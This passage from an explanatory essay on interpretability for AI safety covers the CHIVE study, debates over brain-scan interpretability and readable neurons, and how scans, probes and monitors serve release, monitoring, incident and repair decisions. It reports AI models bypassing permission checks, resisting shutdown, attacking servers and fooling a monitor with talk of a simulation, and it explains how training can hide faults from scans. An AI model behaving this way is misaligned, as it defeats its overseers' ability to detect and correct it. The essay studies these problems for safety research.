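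The written explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured results. They turned edits into claims that a particular change would alter how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15, and left out those in between. For example, the claim about renaming the inputs is true because renaming them moved the rate by 83 points. The false claims are plausible too, because the agent had chosen to try those edits. After removing vague, confounded or irreproducible cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true.

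Another AI model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It could read activations but not change them or rerun the model, because that would have amounted to doing the experiment.

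The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true claims receive 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones receive 0.5 and 0.2. The true claim has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for three different predictors:

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
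|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone. For GPT-5.5 and Opus the differences were 0.01 or less, while two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers also found no benefit on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when they put back all the claims they had filtered out. They then changed the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on the prompts and settings, but neither helped.

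### Why the tools did not help

The predictor did use the tools' output. Gemma once recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave a probability of 0.50 that Gemma would change its answer if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 0.25. Gemma kept its recommendation, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

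In another case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Its prediction before using the tool had been more accurate.

The tools' gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. When a tool changed the predictor's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit wouldn't matter. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

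Karvonen and colleagues also examined what the descriptions contained. For true claims, the descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but these were usually visible in the transcript anyway. The predictor lacked the causal link between them, which the descriptions stated for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised the share to 1.2%.

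Weaker hints were more common. They appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the prediction from the transcript improved the score by only 0.001, which suggests that a careful reader could already find most of that information in the transcript.

The researchers also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same experiments, some about the model itself and some about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the models seem to have learned general patterns of behaviour that an outsider could learn from the same examples. The question isn't settled, because another group has found a small advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task.

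### How far the result reaches

CHIVE's result covers only three kinds of MRI-style readings. Because the predictor could not intervene, the result is not evidence against patching and other mechanistic experiments. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

The same tools had done well on planted faults, probably because these are easier to spot. Narrow training can leave an idea in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as the secret word in the activation oracle tests, and an investigator can look for what doesn't belong. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name "max", so nothing stands out and the investigator has to work out which of many visible details matters.

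In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues consider what the result means for system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Most of CHIVE's behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. System cards discuss more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly, though nobody has shown this. Failure on easy questions with checkable answers is also discouraging for harder ones.

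CHIVE's answers could also be found without reading the model's internals. A full investigation cost about $2 in fees for the AI models that ran it, so a company can test whether a phrase caused a mistake by removing the phrase. Interpretability is most useful where no such check exists, and CHIVE can only stand in for those cases. Without such a stand-in, however, people would have to trust a tool on questions where nobody can find out how often it is wrong. Šekrst and Geld make a similar complaint about the advice to treat readings as ideas and confirm them by other means. They call the advice sound "exactly where it is least needed", because no such confirmation is available for a model's hidden aims and unspoken suspicions.

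A capable model can often produce the right hypothesis without readings, which weakens the defence that readings supply ideas nobody would otherwise have. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four cases from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before that paper appeared, and asked each ten times for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. It is harder to tell which of several hypotheses is correct than to produce them. Readings may be more useful for scanning many transcripts for anything unusual, which CHIVE did not test.

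### What a belief implies

System cards often use readings of a model's internals to report what the model believed, which no rerun can reveal directly. One recent card reported that a model had regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate. This sounds like a statement about the model's state at one moment that makes no prediction.

Evidence that a model believed a bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief. Two models might both bypass the check in 80% of runs, with activations suggesting that they consider it legitimate. When the user states plainly that the bypass is forbidden, the first model's rate drops to 5%, while the second's stays at 80%. The readings are the same, but the belief explains only the first model's behavior, since the second would have bypassed the check anyway. To tell the two apart, researchers have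 to change the instruction or the activation and see whether the behavior changes, as Anthropic did when it added an explicit ban to Opus 4.7's transcript.

Researchers often read a model's internals after it has acted. A model that then represents its earlier action as deceptive may not have intended to deceive when it acted.

Some readings are useful even if nobody can establish their effect on behaviour. For example, a sign that a model suspects it is being tested is a good reason to build a more realistic test. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the sign might mean only that the model represents the prompt as artificial, and that a more realistic prompt would weaken this representation just as it would weaken a belief about being tested.

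Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but they recommend treating causal claims based on them only as suggestive evidence. They note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader of the transcript alone would have concluded. Adding that comparison would take little work, and without it nobody can tell how much the reading of the model's internals contributed.

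### When the reasoning is not written down

All these comparisons depend on how much the transcript reveals. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. This could happen if models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

Even visible reasoning can omit the cause of a decision. CHIVE also tested a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering. One request was to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned how popular the show was. But when the researchers moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Another request was for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model made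 Wilson a peacemaker in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of 30 its reasoning didn't mention how it would portray him.

If transcripts become less informative, internal readings could improve on them more easily, but the readings wouldn't become more accurate. CHIVE's main tests already covered models that wrote down no reasoning, and the tools didn't help there. With reasoning switched on, the score for Qwen3-8B from the transcript alone rose from 0.81 to 0.87. The tools still added nothing, even on claims the predictor had been unsure about.

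The argument for readings is stronger when a model works through several steps in its activations. In the Dallas question, for example, a reader of the transcript might guess the "Texas" step but can't observe it. The more of its work a model does this way, the more a reading could add, though researchers would still need to test whether the unwritten steps affect the outcome. CHIVE mostly studied mistakes and odd choices whose causes were in the prompt, so it can't show how well current tools would recover a long hidden calculation. Researchers could begin to find out by taking problems that a model solves with written reasoning, hiding that reasoning from the predictor and measuring how much of the lost information the tools restore.

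## Which kind of understanding does safety work need?

Whether a reading adds enough to be useful depends on how someone plans to use it. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know that it has no serious hidden fault. An engineer monitoring the released model needs a reliable alarm, even if it doesn't explain what triggered it. Someone investigating an incident mainly needs to know why it happened. Much of the disagreement about what interpretability should aim for comes from researchers having different uses in mind.

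### A scan before release

Amodei wants a "brain scan" mainly to help decide whether to release a model. He argues that testers can't rely on a model's behaviour to find out whether it is deceptive, because deception is what they are testing for. He compares this to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. A scan would look for the tendency to deceive inside the model. He bet on a full "MRI for AI" within five to ten years and set Anthropic a nearer goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

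The published evidence gives little reason to expect Anthropic to meet the 2027 goal. In the CHIVE experiments, for example, three of the best-known tools added nothing to the transcript. Even a scan that detected most problems might miss the ones that matter most. It could be excellent at finding jailbreak weaknesses, which are common and easy to confirm, but poor at finding hidden aims, of which researchers have few confirmed examples.

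Amodei's plan to scan a model, train it and scan it again is also in tension with his earlier warning against training a model to look good on the X-ray. A doctor can safely compare scans from before and after treatment because the drug acts on the disease and doesn't tend to make the scan misleading. A developer who uses the scan to decide when to stop training can't be sure that the training fixed the problem rather than just changing what the scan shows.

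Amodei doesn't think governments should require such scans yet, because it isn't clear what companies should have to do. He would instead have companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. This seems sensible, since a legal duty to pass a scan would give developers a strong reason to train models specifically to pass it.

### Studying models from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott agree that an MRI for AI would be useful but think mechanistic researchers are working at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that a few parts alone would not show. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

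They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind has to leave things out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture everything the weights do, engineers should be able to build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation will tend to omit unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the cases where an AI system is dangerous.

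The article supports this with a list of disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, but with a different dataset the same neuron responded to quite different sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

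Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more effort into representation engineering, the approach behind the "LAT scan", which Hendrycks helped to develop.

The argument about length is convincing against a complete explanation that fits in someone's head, but a partial explanation can be short and still useful. The Texas step can be described in one sentence, and replacing Texas with California changed the answer as expected from that description. A similar description of one dangerous mechanism would be valuable even if we didn't understand the rest of the model. The comparison with weather is also weaker than it seems, because forecasters' computer models do calculate from the laws of physics, but for large blocks of air instead of single molecules. Features and circuits may turn out to be comparable units in AI models.

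Top-down methods also have trouble with unusual cases. A single direction for honesty is a much shorter summary of a model than any circuit, so it leaves out even more. In AuditBench, the investigating agent was less successful when models were pushed towards honesty than when it just chatted with them.

### Judging tools by what they can do

Nanda once hoped for the complete explanation that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider out of reach. By July 2025, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he thought this most ambitious vision was probably dead. In remarks quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says models have proved too messy for researchers to offer the robust guarantees some people want. But he adds that the field has already produced things useful for safety, and could produce more if it accepted partial understanding.

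*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, turns this view into a way of working. Researchers should start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a *proxy task*, a measurable test that stands in for it. DeepMind's comparison of probes on harmful prompts is an example. A summary of the post advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. Researchers can also do exploratory work if they limit the time they spend on it and then check the result on a proxy task. In a talk about the change, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply steering the activations worked better than more complex methods.

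One objection is that this standard would have ruled out much of the best science. One commenter on the post imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, and considering only plans that might work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping interpretability tools but judging them by a chosen performance measure. Such a measure can mislead. For example, a probe that only detects question marks would have scored well on DeepMind's original data.

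A proxy task also needs known answers, so it can't directly show how a tool performs on hidden aims that nobody has found. This is a good reason to keep funding some research that has no immediate use, but not to trust a tool that has failed on simpler problems. Nanda's standard is better for a company that wants to rely on a tool this year.

### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire revived the hope of understanding whole networks with the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known example of superposition, a car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over neurons that detect dogs. The example came from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) dates the essay to 15 October and describes the public argument that followed.

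If the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons to save space, later neurons should recover it by reading that combination. Cammarata reports that none do, and he knows of no second published example. Another famous neuron in the same model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026).

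Cammarata also retrained the model. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he used modern improvements to the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a good test of the superposition theory, which predicts more jumbled neurons in smaller versions because a network mixes unrelated concepts when it runs short of neurons. Instead, the smaller versions' neurons stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general, which larger versions divided into many kinds of car.

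His evidence on language models is more preliminary. He treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately, calling each a "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

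Cammarata thinks many neurons that look jumbled started with one function and grew into related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. The percentages therefore depend on a judgement about how closely related two functions must be to count as one. Cammarata warns against taking them too precisely and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

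If he is right, mechanistic research becomes easier because researchers could trace circuits in the original network without training transcoders, as a commenter on *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) points out. They would then avoid much of the objection to studying a stand-in, as Arora and colleagues did when they found the Texas step in Llama's own neurons.

Critics mostly question how much follows from this. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.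 Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can describe, while Hilton is talking about how the whole model works. Similarly, a programmer may know what every variable in a program stands for and still not know what the program will do.

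Readable neurons might not make MRI-style readings easier either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects features to be packed together in the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer adds its results to. Probes and the Jacobian lens usually read this stream, so overlapping features would still be a problem for them.

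In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, its researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of a Qwen model and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore be cleaner when measured by share but still have many more neurons for a person to follow.

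A small average rise in loss can also hide large errors in rare cases. Loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the average loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 per token. If the whole rise fell on one token in 100, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, which would divide the probability of the correct token by about 330 (e^5.8 ≈ 330). Nobody has shown that the missing neurons matter in this way, but a small average rise is compatible with it.

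testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original reasons for this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appeared in use. A neuron's label depends on the texts that researchers happened to examine, and the BERT neuron shows how completely the pattern can change with another dataset. For safety, a label needs to predict what the neuron will do on text unlike anything used to write it. Retraining InceptionV1 supports Cammarata's account of how neurons form, but it does not provide that test for a language model.

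### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Researchers need only one good example to show that a model has a fault. A trigger phrase that makes the model write malicious code is proof enough, even if they understand nothing else about the model. To show that no such phrase exists, they would need to know that they had looked everywhere.

Ordinary testing can't provide that assurance. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of requests, and the tests are an independent random sample of those requests, the chance that *n* tests all come back clean is:

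*(1 − p)ⁿ*

A model that fails 3 in every 10,000 requests still has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If users sent it 100 million requests a day, it would fail about 30,000 times a day. The failure rate in real use could be even higher, because real requests may differ from the tests and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

A full account of the model's mechanisms would avoid this problem, at least in principle, because researchers could work out how the model would respond to requests nobody had tried. This is the best argument for the ambitious research that Nanda's team has moved away from. But the account would have to be nearly complete. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2% to 4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account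 for a simple grammatical task, so a harmful mechanism could easily lie within the part not yet understood. It could also consist of neurons that each have a harmless label, if the harm comes from how they work together.

Partial understanding can still narrow the search for faults. If researchers know that a certain kind of fault requires access to a certain kind of information, they can look for that information or try to block it. Both approaches depend on researchers having thought of the right kind of fault.

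### Four decisions

This difference between finding a fault and ruling one out makes some safety decisions much harder than others.

| Decision | What someone needs to know | Most useful evidence now | Most costly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Whether it has any serious fault, even in untested conditions | Behavioural tests and evidence about what it is able to do | Clearing a dangerous model |
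| Watching it in use | Whether something is going wrong now | Probes and monitors that read the transcript | Missing an action that nobody can reverse |
| Responding to an incident | Why the model acted as it did | Counterfactual experiments | Mistaking a general fault for an isolated one |
| Repairing the model | Which change will remove the cause | Data attribution, model diffing and retraining | Hiding the fault instead of removing it |

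### Releasing a model

No kind of study can yet rule out a serious hidden fault in an advanced model, so companies have to argue for safety in other ways. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a detailed attempt to do so. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post about the report, says it is 186 pages long and lists three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

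METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. The review found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. When METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, its main concern was that the evidence was too weak for the conclusion.

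In that review, published in October, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

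The current case that the models are safe therefore rests largely on what they can't do. This is a reasonable argument, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims, and the argument doesn't require reading those aims. But it gets weaker as models become more capable, and nothing in METR's review suggests that readings of a model's internals are ready to replace it.

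The August report also covers some lapses in Anthropic's own practice, several of which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading and trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It also once let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. The grading matters for the same reason as Amodei's warning about the X-ray. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a transcript that shows no problems is weaker evidence about the model.

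Interpretability is more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. A feature that reliably produces deception when researchers strengthen it is a reason to investigate, and a confirmed trigger may be a reason to delay. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows what share of real hidden aims a test would catch.

A company that wrongly delays a safe model loses money and deprives people of the model's benefits, but it can correct the error later. If it wrongly approves a dangerous model for release, every user is exposed to the same fault at once, and the company can't take back the weights if it has published them.

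### Watching a model in use

To detect harmful requests, an engineer can use any pattern in the activations that reliably accompanies them, even if the pattern plays no part in how the model answers. MRI-style reading therefore works best for this kind of monitoring, and a plain probe is usually the first tool to try because running it on every request takes almost no compute.

The main difficulty is the number of false alarms, which a second check can reduce. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a probe catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The company then has about 10,089 alarms, far too many for people to read. A language model could read those transcripts, keeping 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms:

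*real cases kept = 0.9 × 90 = 81*

*false alarms kept = 0.02 × 9,999 ≈ 200*

People would have 281 cases to examine, and 29% of them would be actually harmful. The expensive second check would run on only about 1% of the requests. The system would miss 19 of the 100 harmful requests.

These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. During Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5's talk of a simulation led a monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. A probe that reads activations might have avoided this mistake, or it might have picked up the same claim and made the same mistake. Finding out requires testing both checks on the same cases. Engineers also have to repeat the test whenever they train the model further, since Dingeto's probes stopped working after only a little more training.

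The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the alarm does. A false alarm wastes some reading time if it only saves a transcript for later, but it stops legitimate work if it blocks the user. When an agent can delete files or attack other systems, a missed action usually does more harm than a short pause, so a lower threshold makes sense for such agents than for a chatbot discussing recipes.

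### Responding to an incident

After an incident, investigators have a real fault to study and can concentrate on one action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that they most need to know the model's motive for that action, because a confused model needs a different remedy from one that is evading oversight.

But a company can't always wait for the answer. It may have to disconnect an agent or revoke its passwords within minutes, and those steps make sense under either explanation. Anthropic's incidents also show that a motive may be unclear even after a long investigation. Its researchers could still identify changes that made the models stop, and finding those changes may be more useful at first than settling what the models believed.

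Motive matters more when the company decides whether the problem is confined to that situation. A model that attacked a server because of one ambiguous instruction might be safe once someone corrects the instruction, but a model that habitually finds excuses to continue may do something quite different next time. If investigators mistake the second kind for the first, the company will fix the instruction and redeploy the model. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. If Google's researchers had mistaken Gemini's resistance to shutdown for a drive to survive, they might have spent months training against a motive that the evidence did not support.

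Counterfactual experiments are the best available way to tell these cases apart. Investigators can do them without reading the model's internals, but they need to be able to run the model, which METR's investigators couldn't do after the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping the model and the files and messages it saw in a secure, isolated system would protect the public while preserving the best evidence.

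### Repairing the model

To repair a model, developers need to know what causes a fault, not only which features or weights are associated with it. Resetting the weights that had revealed the trigger of Khilar's backdoor did not remove the backdoor. A developer who assumed those weights were the cause would have erased the evidence and left the fault in place.

Mechanistic experiments can prevent this mistake by showing which components the behaviour depends on. But developers don't always need to identify a circuit to fix a model. Goodfire made harmful responses much rarer by removing the suspect training examples and retraining, without tracing how those examples had changed the model. The result is persuasive because Goodfire measured the behaviour directly in the retrained model. Removing examples and retraining is often the most practical approach when only one recent stage of training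 could be responsible. It is much harder when the cause lies in the original training, which may be too expensive to repeat.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated another possible repair by suppressing the "toxic persona" feature, which also suppressed the misaligned behaviour. This can be quick, but it leaves the changed weights in place, so the developer has to keep suppressing the feature. The developer also has to check that the model can't produce the same behaviour in another way, as the network with a backup unit could.

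Even a careful developer can end up hiding a fault by relying on one test to judge every repair. Suppose a scan correctly flags 100 faulty models. Each round of retraining removes the fault in 70% of the models still flagged and hides it from the scan in another 20%, while the last 10% stay flagged and go through another round. The developer repeats this until every model passes. The share that still has the fault is:

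*hidden / (removed + hidden) = 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.22*

All 100 models now have clean scans, but about 22 of them are still faulty. Scanning them again would not show which ones, however accurate the scan was at the start.

A test that wasn't used in the repair could find some of the 22. It might be a counterfactual experiment in new situations, or a second reading that relies on different information. The developer would have to keep its results away from the people and programs doing the retraining, because it would also start to lose its value once they used it to choose between repairs.
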